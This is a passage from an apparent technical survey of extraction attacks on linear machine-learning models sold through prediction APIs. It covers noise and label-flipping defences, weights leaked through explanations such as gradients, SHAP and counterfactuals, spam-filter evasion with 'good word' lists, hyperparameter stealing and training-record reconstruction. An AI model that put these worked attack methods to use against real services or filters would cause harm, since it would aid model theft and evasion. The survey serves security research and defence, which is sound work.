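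Li and colleagues tested the attack on three logistic regression models protected by BDPL, a method that randomly flips labels near the decision boundary. The table shows how often the copy's labels agreed with the target's:

| Queries | Mushroom | Iris | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61% | 62% | 67% |
| 5,000 | 75% | 81% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 81% | 88% | 88% |
| 15,000 | 82% | 84% | 86% |
| 20,000 | 88% | 88% | 88% |

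At Amazon's price, 20,000 queries cost $2. Yan and colleagues report agreement above 80% on Mushroom and three other data sets. The protection had some effect, since Tramèr and colleagues reached over 99% agreement on undefended models with an average of 827 labels.

Li and colleagues also give results for three linear regression models, but the models had no protection, so the results are not evidence about noise. They are also hard to explain, because d + 1 exact answers should have brought the copy's mean squared error to zero, but on a data set about forest fires it fell only from 0.60 to 0.54 as the number of queries rose from 1,000 to 20,000.

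### Noise that changes between queries

Both groups blame the attack's success on noise that always has the same distribution, and both propose to vary it.

In Li and colleagues' defence, the service shuffles all users' queries into groups of d + 1 and chooses new noise levels for each group. It adds noise to the input before scoring and to the output afterwards. If too few queries arrive to fill a group, it makes up the rest. An optimisation algorithm looks for the smallest noise that still distorts each recovered weight by a set amount. The researchers admit that this algorithm may be too slow for models with many features.

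The protected logistic models gave users correct labels about 86% of the time, compared with about 90% for models that had noise added only during training. Copies made by query flooding agreed with the target on only about 50% of inputs, no better than random guessing. For linear regression, users got predictions with a mean squared error of at most about 0.45, while the copies' error was above 15.

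The failure of this one attack doesn't show that the model is safe. Averaging cancels out independent errors with a mean of zero even if some are larger than others, as long as none are enormous. The copies were also over 30 times worse than the answers used to build them, which is suspicious. Solving a minimal set of equations can magnify errors, as the condition number shows. An attacker would do better to fit all the answers by least squares, which Li and colleagues did not test. The largest linear model has 529 features. If its answers have independent errors with a mean square of 0.45, fitting 20,000 answers should leave a mean squared error of about 0.012 on similar inputs.

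Yan and colleagues make the noise grow with the amount of information that a user has already extracted. The service estimates this leakage by comparing the user's queries and answers with the training data. It then sets a privacy budget for the next answer, where a smaller budget means more noise:

privacy budget = sqrt(c(T - L))

Here L is the leakage so far, T is the most the owner will accept, and c is a constant that makes the total budget run out when L reaches T. In the paper's example, T is 10 and the budget for one answer starts at 1, falls to 0.71 at a leakage of 5 and reaches zero at 10. If BDPL uses these budgets, the service flips 16% of the labels near the boundary at first, 21% at a leakage of 5 and 50% at 10.

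With this defence, copies made by query flooding reached only 50% to 60% agreement. The service's own accuracy ranged from 0.84 to 0.96, depending on the total budget and the threshold. The cost falls on the heaviest users, because an honest customer with many varied queries also uses up the budget and gets worse answers. Yan and colleagues again tested only query flooding, and they say that their method slows the attack down without eliminating it. They also leave the problem of several colluding customers largely to future work. (A later section covers services that monitor their clients without adding noise.)

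### What differential privacy protects

Both defences use differential privacy, a technique designed to protect the people in a data set. A randomised algorithm is differentially private if changing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^(privacy budget). Many versions, including the one Li and colleagues use, also allow a small additional difference. If training is differentially private, nobody can learn much about any one borrower from the finished model.

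Training with differential privacy does not hide the model itself. If an owner sets every weight and the intercept of a logistic model to zero without looking at the data, the training is perfectly private, with a privacy budget of zero, because no record influences the result. The model returns 0.5 for every input, and an attacker recovers its parameters with the usual d + 1 queries. More generally, an owner who trains a model with differential privacy could publish all the weights without weakening the guarantee. Li and colleagues similarly point out that when a method adds noise during training, the finished model is still linear, so equation solving still works.

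To protect the parameters, the owner would have to treat them as the secret record, so that two models with different weights give answers that customers can hardly tell apart. Suppose the owner of the example model wants to hide whether w1 is 2 or 2.1. At (1, 0), the score is then 2.5 or 2.6. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a single answer is weak evidence of which is true. But averaging 100 answers reduces the noise to 0.01, which puts the two possibilities ten standard deviations apart. A fixed amount of noise therefore gives less protection as the attacker sends more queries, and to maintain that protection the owner has to keep increasing the noise or stop answering.

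### Noise near the decision boundary

An owner can also try to protect only the boundary. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019) observe in *BDPL* that most label-only attacks rely on inputs close to the boundary, while most ordinary customers ask about inputs further away. Their method randomly flips labels only for inputs within a chosen distance Δ of the boundary.

The service tests whether an input lies in this zone by moving each feature up and down by Δ and checking whether the label changes, which takes up to 2d extra predictions. If we measure distance by the sum of the absolute changes, an input to the example model is |z|/2 from the boundary. With Δ = 1/8, the value Li and colleagues used, the zone contains inputs with a score between -0.25 and 0.25, or a probability between 0.438 and 0.562. If both features are uniformly distributed between -1 and 1, this is 12.5% of inputs.

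The guarantee concerns pairs of inputs in the zone. After seeing both noisy labels, an attacker who started with no opinion should still be unsure whether the true labels are the same or different. The odds must stay between e^(-β) and e^β, where β is the privacy budget. Zheng and colleagues achieve this by flipping each label in the zone with probability

1/2 - sqrt(e^(2β) - 1)/(2 + 2e^β)

A budget of 1 gives a flip rate of 16%, so 2% of all answers from the example model would be wrong. A budget of 0.01 raises the flip rate to 46%, so 5.8% would be wrong.

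The guarantee covers only two answers at a time, so it does not support Zheng and colleagues' claim that the attacker cannot locate the boundary within the zone "no matter how many queries" the attacker sends. The service stores each noisy label and returns it if the attacker repeats the input, so sending the same query many times does not average out the noise. The survey *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) reports that a later extraction attack defeats the method if the service does not store the labels. But even with storage, the attacker can change an input by a millionth and get a new random flip, while the true label almost always stays the same. Even at a flip rate of 46%, a majority vote over about 1,100 of these near-copies gives the true label 99% of the time and costs 11 cents at Amazon's price.

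The defence also reveals the boundary through the edges of the zone, as with the withheld labels that Gaikwad studied. Along the x1 axis of the example model, labels are consistent up to x1 = -0.375, random from there to -0.125, and consistent again beyond that, so the boundary is halfway, at -0.25. The attacker can find both edges with line searches, testing a few dozen near-copies at each step if the flip rate is 16%.

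A later journal version, *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2022), extends the method to several classes and adds a variant in which the zone has no sharp edge. This makes the zone harder to find, but it also puts some wrong labels outside it, where most ordinary customers' inputs lie.

### Flipping labels everywhere

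A simpler defence flips every label with the same probability ρ, wherever the input lies. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that this cannot stop extraction at any flip rate below one half. Suppose an attack needs q queries without noise and fails with probability at most δ. The attacker can send each query many times and take the majority answer. The noisy attack then fails with probability at most 2δ and needs

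8/(1 - 2ρ)^2 · q · ln(q/δ)

queries in total. The theorem also covers defences whose flip rate varies between inputs, as long as ρ is the highest rate and the service draws a new random answer each time.

The table applies the formula to an attack that needs 900 queries without noise, with δ = 0.01:

| Flip rate | Repeats per query | Total queries | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 143 | 129,000 | $13 |
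| 25% | 365 | 329,000 | $33 |
| 40% | 2,282 | 2.05 million | $205 |
| 49% | 228,000 | 205 million | $20,500 |

At 50% the answers contain no information, and customers have no reason to pay for them. Above 50%, everyone can simply reverse the labels.

Actual attacks can need far fewer queries than the formula suggests. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a flip rate of 40% on the 64-feature classifier of handwritten digits. They recovered its weights to within 10^-4 with 36,546 queries, which cost $3.65. They used dimension coupling instead of a majority vote. Dimension coupling, an algorithm by Chen and colleagues, finds the direction of the weights two features at a time.

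With noisy labels, this algorithm never rules out a direction. It assigns a probability to every possible direction and chooses each query so that the directions predicting "yes" have a total probability of one half. At a flip rate of 40%, a "yes" multiplies the probabilities of those directions by 1.2 and those of the others by 0.8. A wrong answer therefore has a limited effect, which later answers correct. The attacker needs to know the flip rate, but can estimate it by querying one input many times.

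No attack could do much better. A label with a 40% flip rate carries only about 0.029 bits of information. Recovering this classifier takes about 840 bits, by the counting argument in the previous section, so an attack needs about 29,000 noisy labels.

Storing the answers doesn't help against this attack either. The algorithm measures inputs from a point on the boundary, and the label depends only on the direction from that point, so moving an input slightly further in the same direction gives the attacker a new query with the same true label.

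The defence costs honest customers much more than it costs the attacker. When it flips 40% of the answers, a customer has to buy hundreds of answers to get one reliable label, while the attacker gets a copy of the model with practically no errors for less than four dollars.

### Drawing a new classifier for every query

Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang proposed a subtler defence in 2014. The owner trains a distribution of linear classifiers, chosen so that almost any classifier drawn from it predicts well. For each query, the service draws one at random and returns the label it predicts.

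Adding noise to the parameters concentrates the errors near the boundary without requiring the service to define a zone around it. Suppose the service adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each of the example model's three parameters. The label practically never changes at (1, 0), where the score is 2.5. It flips about 5% of the time at (0, 0) and about 37% of the time at (-0.2, 0), where the score is only 0.1.

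In the inventors' tests on 15 data sets, attackers' errors were typically about ten times larger than against a fixed classifier. Chandrasekaran and colleagues confirmed that the best algorithms for choosing queries fail here because they choose inputs very close to the boundary. The flip rate there was about one half on average and sometimes higher, so the theorem no longer applies and a majority vote can be wrong.

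They then broke the defence with a cruder attack that doesn't require finding the boundary. The attacker draws random inputs in all directions, multiplies each by +1 if the answer is "yes" and by -1 if it is "no", and adds up the results. The sum points roughly in the direction of the weights. The parts of the inputs at right angles to the weights cancel out because they are equally likely to count positively or negatively, while the parts along the weights add up because the answer is right more often than wrong.

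The attack needs many more queries than a line search, since halving the error takes about four times as many. Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed at most about 10,000 queries, or $1, for an error of 0.1. That is an angle of almost 6 degrees between the true and recovered weights, so the copy would mislabel about 3% of inputs spread evenly in all directions. An error of 0.001 took about 10 million queries, or $1,000. The defence therefore offers real protection against an attacker who wants precise weights, but hardly any against one who wants a usable copy. (The proof assumes equal, independent noise in every weight. The original defence can use other distributions, and there the evidence comes from the experiments.)

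*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, had already pointed out that the inventors showed only that the recovered weights differ from the average classifier's. They had not shown that the defence stops an attacker from learning a good classifier. Since the random classifiers are all accurate, most of the labels an attacker gets are correct. Attackers who used their copy to evade the classifier still succeeded 65% of the time on some data sets, down from 80%.

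### What noise costs the customer

An attacker can train a model on the service's answers, and the accuracy that customers pay for also makes those answers good training data. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) proves a general version of this for services that choose at random between several classifiers. If the owner can learn each classifier efficiently from data, an attacker can efficiently learn a copy that disagrees with the service at most about twice as often as the least accurate classifier makes errors. The proof assumes that the attacker sees many answers for typical inputs.

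To see why, suppose a service switches at random between two classifiers, each wrong on 5% of inputs, so they disagree on at most 10%. If an attacker copies one of them, the copy can differ from the service only when the service uses the other, which is half the time. The copy therefore disagrees with at most 5% of the answers. A customer who asks the service the same question twice would also get different answers up to 5% of the time, so the copy matches the service as often as a second call would.

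To make the copy worse, the owner needs classifiers that disagree more often, so at least one of them has to make more mistakes. Vorobeychik and Li tested this on Enron emails by training two spam filters on separate sets of features. Switching randomly between the filters made the copies less accurate, but this effect shrank as the owner used more training data, because the two filters became more alike. They also calculated that an owner who has two classifiers and values both accuracy and secrecy should typically either choose each half the time or always use the better one. Switching is worthwhile only if the two disagree often enough to justify the lost accuracy.

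*A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) describes a similar trade-off for methods that flip labels near the boundary. It compares the usefulness of the service with that of the copy and derives a 45-degree line for certain pairs of attack and defence. Along this line, reducing the copy's accuracy by one point also reduces the accuracy customers receive by one point.

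With numeric noise, the attacker's copy can even be more precise than the answers the service sells. In the 100-feature example, each customer receives a score with an error of about 0.1, but an attacker who fits a model to 10,100 such answers can predict the true score of a similar input to within about 0.01. The owner can prevent this by adding errors that don't average to zero, but that biases customers' answers as well as the copy.

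## Explanations that give the weights away

An explanation often contains a number for each of the d features, so a single explanation can give an attacker as much information as d exact scores. For linear models, several common kinds of explanation are simple transformations of the weights.

How much an explanation helps depends on what else the service returns. For a model with 100 features, one explanation can replace 101 exact scores, which saves about a cent at Amazon's 2016 price. If the service otherwise returns only labels, the explanation can replace about 100 line searches, or some 2,100 queries. The saving matters most where each query requires a loan application, because nobody can file 2,100 of them but an applicant can get an explanation from a single rejection letter.

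### Gradients

A model's gradient measures how fast the output changes with each feature. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, often show this gradient. For a linear score, the gradient equals the weight vector w at every input. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that one gradient query therefore reveals all the weights.

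If the service explains the probability instead of the score, the gradient is p(1 - p)w. At (0, 0), the example model would return (0.470, -0.235). An attacker who also receives the probability, 0.6225, can divide the gradient by p(1 - p) = 0.235 to get w = (2, -1). The logit of the same probability gives b = 0.5, so one query is enough to recover the whole model, however many features it has.

Some services process the gradient before showing it. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many slightly altered copies of the input, and integrated gradients average them along a path from a baseline input. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, and report that this processing weakened one attack on neural networks for harder images. Averaging does not protect a linear score, because its gradient is the same at every input. Integrated gradients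 also multiply each weight by the feature's difference from the baseline, but the attacker can divide this out if the baseline is known.

### Attributions

SHAP, a popular explanation method, divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. For a linear score with independent features, feature i receives

wi(xi - mean of xi)

Suppose the features of the example model have means of 0.5 and 0.25, which the attacker doesn't know:

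| Input | Attribution of x1 | Attribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | -1 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | -0.75 |

Both features rise by 1 between the two inputs, so the changes in the attributions are the weights, 2 and -1. The unknown means cancel in the subtraction, and the attacker can then use the weights to calculate the means. Two explained inputs are enough for any number of numeric features, as long as the inputs differ in every feature. A field with k categories takes k inputs, but the attacker can vary all the fields at once.

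The attributions add up to the score minus the average score. If the service also returns the average, here 1.25, the attacker can compute the score at (0, 0) as 1.25 - 1 + 0.25 = 0.5, which is the intercept. Otherwise, the attacker can find the intercept with one line search on the labels.

Versions of SHAP that account for correlated features mix several weights into each attribution, and versions that explain the probability give attributions that are not linear in the features. In both cases the attributions still add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. An attacker who knows the average can add it back to recover the prediction, then solve the usual d + 1 equations.

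Oksuz and colleagues describe a study by Toma and Kikuchi which shows that exact attributions from a linear regression also reveal the customer's input. Someone who knows the example model and its means and sees the attributions (-1, 0.25) in another person's report can solve the formula for the input and get (0, 0).

A service may list the most important features in order without giving the numbers. The attacker can then search for inputs where the order changes. With x2 = 0, the two attributions are equal at x1 = 0.625, and with x2 = 1 they are equal at x1 = 0.125. Raising x2 by 1 therefore changes the x1 value where they are equal by -0.5, which is w2/w1. This search takes about as many queries as finding the decision boundary, so a ranking without numbers gives the attacker little more than a label does.

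LIME, another common method, fits a simple model to the target's outputs near the input. If both this model and the target's score are linear in the raw features, the model's coefficients are the target's weights, apart from any shrinkage from the fitting method. LIME often sorts numeric features into bins first. *Cutpurse* (2026) notes that LIME's explanations then reveal the bin edges, whereas SHAP does not explicitly show where along a feature the decision changes.

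*AUTOLYCUS* (2023) uses both methods less directly. The attacker uses the explanations to choose which features to vary, then trains a copy on the resulting labels. On a breast cancer data set, the copies reached a similarity of up to 1 with 100 queries. That is a good result for an attack that also works on decision trees. Against a linear score, however, the attack wastes most of the information, since two exact SHAP explanations would have been enough to calculate the weights.

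### The nearest counterfactual

Counterfactual explanations of a linear model do convey its internal logic, although *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) reports that some early work held otherwise about counterfactual explanations in general.

The example model outputs "yes" at (0, 0), and the nearest "no" by straight-line distance begins at (-0.2, 0.1). The shortest path from a point to the boundary line is perpendicular to it, and so are the weights, so the step (-0.2, 0.1) must be a multiple of the weights. The step leads from "yes" to "no", so it points opposite to the weights, which have the direction (2, -1). The boundary passes through (-0.2, 0.1), so b = 0.5 if the weights are scaled to (2, -1).

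One query has located the entire boundary, and with 100 features it would still take only one. The scale of the parameters stays unknown, as with labels. If the service also returns the probability, the attacker knows the score z and can calculate the true weights from the step s:

w = -z·s/(s·s)

Here z = 0.5 and s·s = 0.05, so w = -10·(-0.2, 0.1) = (2, -1).

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) uses the same fact for auditing. An auditor can check whether a secret lending model takes postcodes into account with one counterfactual, because the step from the input to the counterfactual changes the postcode feature only if its weight is not zero. Without explanations, the auditor would need on the order of d·log(1/ε) labels.

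### From trained copies to exact recovery

*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) describes the first attacks, which added each counterfactual to the copy's training data as a labelled example and did not use this geometry. The targets were small neural networks. With 1,000 queries, the copies agreed with the targets on about 94% of test inputs for the Adult data, 93% for a data set on reoffending and 98% for one on credit card defaults. A copy of the Adult model trained on 8,059 labels without explanations reached only 81%.

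Wang and colleagues found a flaw in this approach. A training algorithm tends to put the boundary midway between examples with different labels, but the true boundary is right next to the counterfactual and may be far from the original input. In the example, a copy trained on (0, 0) and (-0.2, 0.1) would have its boundary near (-0.1, 0.05) and an intercept half the true value.

They fixed this by sending the counterfactual back as a new query and asking for its counterfactual. The two counterfactuals lie at equal distances on either side of the boundary. For a linear model, they proved that one such pair is enough to build a copy with 100% agreement, even if the service overshoots the boundary. Suppose the service only suggests inputs where the new label has a probability of at least 0.6. From (0, 0), it returns (-0.362, 0.181), and from there it returns (-0.038, 0.019). The midpoint is (-0.2,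 0.1), which is exactly on the boundary. An attacker who knows the 0.6 rule also learns the scale of the weights, because the scores at the two points are -0.405 and 0.405. A suggestion exactly on the boundary would not reveal that scale.

This trick requires a service that explains both approvals and rejections, while most lenders would only explain rejections. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore studied one-sided explanations. For linear models, they give the probability that n random queries are enough as

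1 - (1 - v)^n

where v is the share of inputs that the model rejects. The attacker only has to hit one rejected input. If both features range from -1 to 1, the example model rejects 37.5% of inputs, so ten random queries succeed with a probability of 99%. An attacker who already knows of a rejected applicant needs one.

For neural networks, Dissanayake and Dutta changed the training method so that the copy gives each counterfactual a probability of about 0.5 or more, without placing it far inside the "yes" region. With 400 queries, this raised the copy's agreement with the original model on the credit card data from 89% to 99%.

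### How the choice of distance changes the query count

The right-angle argument relies on straight-line distance. Otto and colleagues worked out what happens with other distances, and proved these upper bounds in 2026:

| Explanation | Distance | Explained queries | Extra label queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Differentiable | 1 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | Not differentiable | d + 1 | 0 |
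| Robust counterfactual | Differentiable | 1 | 1 |
| Robust counterfactual | Not differentiable | d + 1 | d + 1 |

The bounds are for locating the boundary. For an ordinary counterfactual, the attacker also needs one label to know which side is "yes".

The difference comes from the shape of the region within a given distance of the input. As this region expands, it first touches the boundary at the counterfactual. With straight-line distance, the region is a ball. Only one plane can touch a ball at a given point without cutting into it, so the point of contact determines the angle of the boundary. The same holds for every differentiable distance, because its region has no corners or edges. The step from the input to the counterfactual may no longer be parallel to the weights, but the attacker can calculate their direction from the gradient of the distance.

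City-block distance adds up the absolute changes in all features, so the points at a given distance from the input form a diamond with its corners along the axes. The boundary usually touches the diamond at a corner, so the suggestion changes only the feature with the largest absolute weight. From (0, 0), the example model returns (-0.25, 0). The attacker learns one point on the boundary, the sign of w1, and that w2 is no larger than w1 in absolute value. This determines the label in half of all directions around (-0.25, 0), but the exact slope remains unknown because the boundary can tilt a good deal while still touching the same corner.

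A second query determines the boundary. From (0, 1), the service returns (0.25, 1), and the boundary is the line through the two suggested points. Line searches along x1 would find the same two points. With a single-feature counterfactual, the service in effect carries out the line search for the attacker, saving about 20 queries each time.

Another distance counts only the largest change in any feature. With two features, the points at a given distance form a square, and the suggestion usually moves every feature up or down by the same amount. From (0, 0), the suggestion is (-0.167, 0.167), which reveals the sign of each weight but not its size.

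In general, d independent points determine the boundary. Otto and colleagues' algorithm uses one query to find the direction in which the suggestions move, then chooses d more inputs whose counterfactuals are guaranteed to be independent. If the first inputs it tries lie on the boundary, the algorithm can take up to 2d - 1 queries. An attacker who sends d random inputs would almost always succeed without the extra query.

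Otto and colleagues conclude that owners can increase privacy by choosing a non-differentiable distance. This helps when each query is expensive, but for a programming interface it only raises the number of queries an attacker needs back to the number needed with exact scores.

A robust counterfactual requires every input within a given radius of the suggestion to receive the new label, so an applicant who slightly misses the suggested income still gets approved. With straight-line distance and a radius of 0.1, the suggestion for the input (0, 0) moves from (-0.2, 0.1) to (-0.289, 0.145). The attacker can recover the boundary point by moving 0.1 back toward (0, 0).

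Otto and colleagues see the additional label queries as another layer of privacy, but they add little protection because services normally send the label with the explanation. With straight-line distance, the attacker doesn't even need the label to place the boundary, which always lies between the input and the suggestion. The bounds assume that the attacker knows the radius. If the radius is secret and the service explains both decisions, the attacker can use Wang and colleagues' midpoint to find the boundary instead.

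### Rounded and restricted suggestions

The bounds also assume that features can take any real value and that each suggestion is the exact optimum. Otto and colleagues acknowledge that real systems often have categorical features, features that cannot change, and search methods that do not find the exact optimum.

Limits on the features can mislead an attacker who relies on one query. If both features of the example model must lie between -1 and 1, the service cannot suggest the nearest boundary point to (-1, -1), which is (-0.8, -1.1), so it returns (-0.75, -1) instead. Only x1 has changed, so the attacker would wrongly conclude that w2 is zero. The attacker can detect the problem by noticing that x2 sits at its limit, and can avoid it by using a different starting point. Dissanayake and Dutta's formula does not cover this case.

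A sensible service also won't suggest changing features that applicants can't control, such as age. If it freezes these features, the step still gives the relative weights of the others. The attacker can find each frozen weight with one more query by changing that feature in the input and observing how far the suggestion shifts. With k frozen features, k + 1 explanations are enough under straight-line distance.

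Rounding distorts the estimated ratio of the weights most when the step is short. If the service rounds suggestions to one decimal, the step from (0.1, 0) becomes (-0.3, 0.1), and the estimated ratio is -3 instead of -2. From (4.1, 0), the step is (-3.5, 1.7) and the estimate is -2.06. An attacker therefore gets better estimates by querying inputs far from the boundary.

Dissanayake and Dutta measured the effect of different kinds of suggestion on a neural network that assesses home equity loans. Their copies, trained with 200 queries, reached the following agreement:

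| Kind of suggestion | Test inputs | Uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest by straight-line distance | 96% | 95% |
| Nearest by city-block distance | 96% | 95% |
| Some features frozen | 95% | 94% |
| Nearest accepted record | 96% | 95% |
| Robust | 95% | 92% |
| Realistic, from a generative model | 82% | 78% |

Most restrictions barely affected the quality of the copies. Only the generative model, which keeps suggestions close to typical data, made the copies much worse. The attack trains a copy instead of solving for the boundary, so these figures don't apply directly to linear models.

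Against a linear model, an attacker can still use a poor suggestion as long as it changes the label. A line search between the input and the suggestion will find a point on the boundary. If the new label is a rare class, the suggestion also saves the attacker from having to search for a first example of it.

### Defences and how attackers can respond

Some proposals add noise to the explanations. *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) generates counterfactuals with differential privacy. Oksuz and colleagues report that this reduced how often copied neural networks agreed with the original, towards the level that attackers reach without counterfactuals. For a linear model, that level is already high, because attackers can recover the boundary from labels alone.

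Oksuz and colleagues also warn that researchers often test such defences against an attacker who doesn't adapt, although an attacker can combine repeated noisy explanations. Suppose the service adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each feature of its suggestion. An attacker who queries (0, 0) once will typically get the direction of the weights wrong by about 13 degrees. Averaging 100 explanations with independent noise reduces the error to 1.3 degrees. A single query at (10, 0) has an error of only 0.3 degrees, because the suggested step is 41 times longer than from (0, 0). To prevent this, the owner would have to add more noise to longer steps, which would make the advice least reliable for the applicants furthest from approval.

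Monitoring is of little use against an attack that takes one or two queries. Aïvodji and colleagues say their own attack is also hard to detect, because its queries, up to 1,000 of them, look ordinary, do not depend on one another, and can be spread over several accounts. *Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) instead hides a mark in the suggestions so that the owner can later identify a model trained on them. This may help to prove theft, but the owner first needs access to the copy, which a competitor who uses it only internally won't provide.

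A more promising approach is to give true reasons that reveal less. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) proposes Faithful Defense, a method for models made of logical rules. It chooses explanations that reflect the model's reasoning without disclosing the decision boundary. Linear models have no such rules, but a service could give a similar explanation, such as that it rejects every applicant with an income below $30,000 and more than two missed payments, whatever their other answers.

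Yadav and colleagues analyse explanations of this type, called anchors, for linear classifiers. An anchor is a box around the input in which all, or nearly all, inputs get the same label. In the worst case for the auditor, anchors are no more useful than labels, but in experiments typical anchors significantly reduced the number of queries. If the owner chooses the largest possible box, it touches the boundary at a corner, revealing a boundary point. A smaller box doesn't reach the boundary, but it gives the applicant less information about what would have to change.

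## What recovered parameters reveal

Recovered parameters can serve aims other than saving prediction fees. For some of these aims, queries to the model are enough, while others require information that no query can provide:

| Aim | Are queries enough? | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Evading a filter | Yes, even with labels only | Knowing what each change costs |
| Finding the regularisation strength | No | The full training data and the training method |
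| Reconstructing a record from ordinary weights | No | Every other training record |
| Reconstructing records from a kernel model | Yes, with probabilities | The type of kernel |
| Reconstructing faces from a face classifier | Yes, with probabilities | None |
| Reconstructing a deleted record | Only with queries before and after the deletion | A sample of similar data |

### Evading a linear filter

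A spammer wants a message to pass the filter with as few changes as possible, because each change makes it less effective. Lowd and Meek assume that changing feature i costs a fixed amount ai per unit:

cost = a1|change in x1| + ... + ad|change in xd|

Changing feature i by one unit shifts the score by |wi| at a cost of ai, so the shift per unit of cost is |wi|/ai. Changing only the feature with the highest ratio therefore reaches the boundary at the lowest cost.

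In the example model, an applicant at (-1, 0) has a score of -1.5 and gets a "no". Suppose that changing x1 costs 3 per unit and changing x2 costs 1. Raising x1 by 0.75 reaches the boundary at a cost of 2.25. Lowering x2 by 1.5 also reaches it and costs 1.5, which is less even though x2 has half the weight. If x2 reaches the end of its permitted range first, the attacker makes up the rest by raising x1.

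The scale of the weights doesn't affect which ratio is highest, so the attacker can work from labels alone. Lowd and Meek prove that polynomially many labels are enough to get within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest cost.

Words in an email are either present or absent, so the spammer can't use line searches. Lowd and Meek instead give an algorithm that doesn't recover the weights. It starts from a legitimate message and makes it more like the spam, by undoing one difference at a time or replacing two differences with one, as long as the filter still lets the message through. If all word changes count equally, the final message differs from the spam by at most twice as many words as needed to pass the filter.

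They tested this on their Hotmail filters, with 1,000 runs for each filter and word list. The results for the logistic regression filter exclude runs that never found a first change that flipped the label:

| Words the spammer can change | Median changes | Median cost relative to the minimum | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |
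| 1,000 random words | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 |

No run ended more than 50% above the minimum. But disguising one message this way takes thousands of queries, so a spammer would prefer a list of words that works for many messages. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, build such a list by adding single words to a message that the filter only just blocks. If a word gets the message through, the filter must count it as evidence of legitimate email.

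In one experiment, 4,262 queries were enough to find 20 words that would get half of all blocked spam past the logistic regression filter when added to the messages. With 68,987 queries, nine words were enough. A spammer who sent no queries and guessed from public word frequencies would need 149. A naive Bayes filter, another linear model, missed more spam to begin with but was harder to evade, requiring 29 words after a similar number of queries. The logistic regression filter was more vulnerable because it had more large weights.

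Lowd and Meek found only one effective response, which was frequent retraining. After they added disguised messages to the training data, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. But the spammer can query the new filter and build another list, so retraining works only if the owner does it faster than the spammer can adapt.

### Finding the regularisation strength

The regularisation strength, λ, sets how heavily training penalises large weights. Finding a good value usually means training the model many times, so a platform may keep it secret. *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning* (Wang and Gong, 2018) shows how to calculate λ from the finished weights.

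Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on squared weights, chooses w to minimise

||y - Xw||^2 + λ||w||^2

Here each row of X is a training record, and y contains the true outcomes. At the minimum, the gradient is zero. Dividing it by 2 gives

X^T(Xw - y) + λw = 0

An attacker who knows X, y and w can compute everything in this equation except λ. There is one equation per weight and only one unknown, so the attacker solves for λ by least squares:

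λ = w^T X^T(y - Xw)/(w^T w)

For example, suppose an owner trains a linear model without an intercept on two records, (1, 0) with outcome 3 and (0, 1) with outcome -1.5, and gets the weights (2, -1). The model's errors, y - Xw, are 1 and -0.5. The two equations, 2λ = 1 and -λ = -0.5, both give λ = 0.5. Logistic regression works the same way, with predicted probabilities in place of Xw.

Each gradient equation in the attack corresponds to a weight and sums contributions from the entire training set, so more queries to the model cannot replace the training data. Zhao and colleagues incorrectly describe the attack as collecting these equations at different input points.

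This is a strong assumption. A competitor who extracts a lender's model doesn't have the lender's customer records, so they can't calculate λ. The assumption makes more sense when the attacker is a customer of the platform who uploaded the training data and wants to avoid paying for the search for λ.

Wang and Gong tested this on Amazon Machine Learning with half of a data set of 45,210 bank records. They trained a logistic regression on 3% of the training records, extracted its weights with 200 queries and calculated λ. They then trained on all the training records with this λ. This cost $0.16 in total, compared with $1.02 for searching for λ on all the records, and accuracy was 0.92% lower in relative terms. Searching and training on 15% of the records cost about the same but lowered accuracy by 5.1%.

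If the weights exactly minimize the training objective, the calculated λ is exact. In tests with known weights, the relative error was below 10^-4 for all the regression methods. But small errors in the weights can cause large errors in λ. In the two-record example, where the true λ is 0.5, weights that are 2% too small give λ = 0.53. With 1,000 copies of each record and the same true λ, the same 2% error gives about 21, because the error in the first term of the equation grows with the number of records. An attacker who recovers weights from rounded answers may therefore get a useless estimate of λ even if the copied model is good.

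### What ordinary weights reveal about one person

The weights of a linear model contain very little information about any one record. The Adult income model has 109 parameters, while its roughly 34,000 training records contain about 3.7 million feature values. Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025), in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, studied a type of nonlinear model and found that an attacker can reconstruct the whole training set once the model has far more parameters than the training set has feature values. An ordinary scoring model has far fewer parameters than its training set has feature values.

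Even finding out whether a particular person was in the training data is difficult. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, ran a leading attack of this kind on linear models trained on US census data, and it did little better than guessing. Models with more parameters than training records are an exception. Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *Parameters or Privacy*, prove that, for linear regression on normally distributed data, such models become more vulnerable as they gain parameters.

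The weights can still reveal a record to someone who knows all the others. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) again uses the fact that the gradient is zero at the minimum. In a logistic regression without a penalty, each record contributes (p - y)(x, 1) to the gradient, where y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". These contributions sum to zero, so the missing record's contribution is minus the sum of the others.

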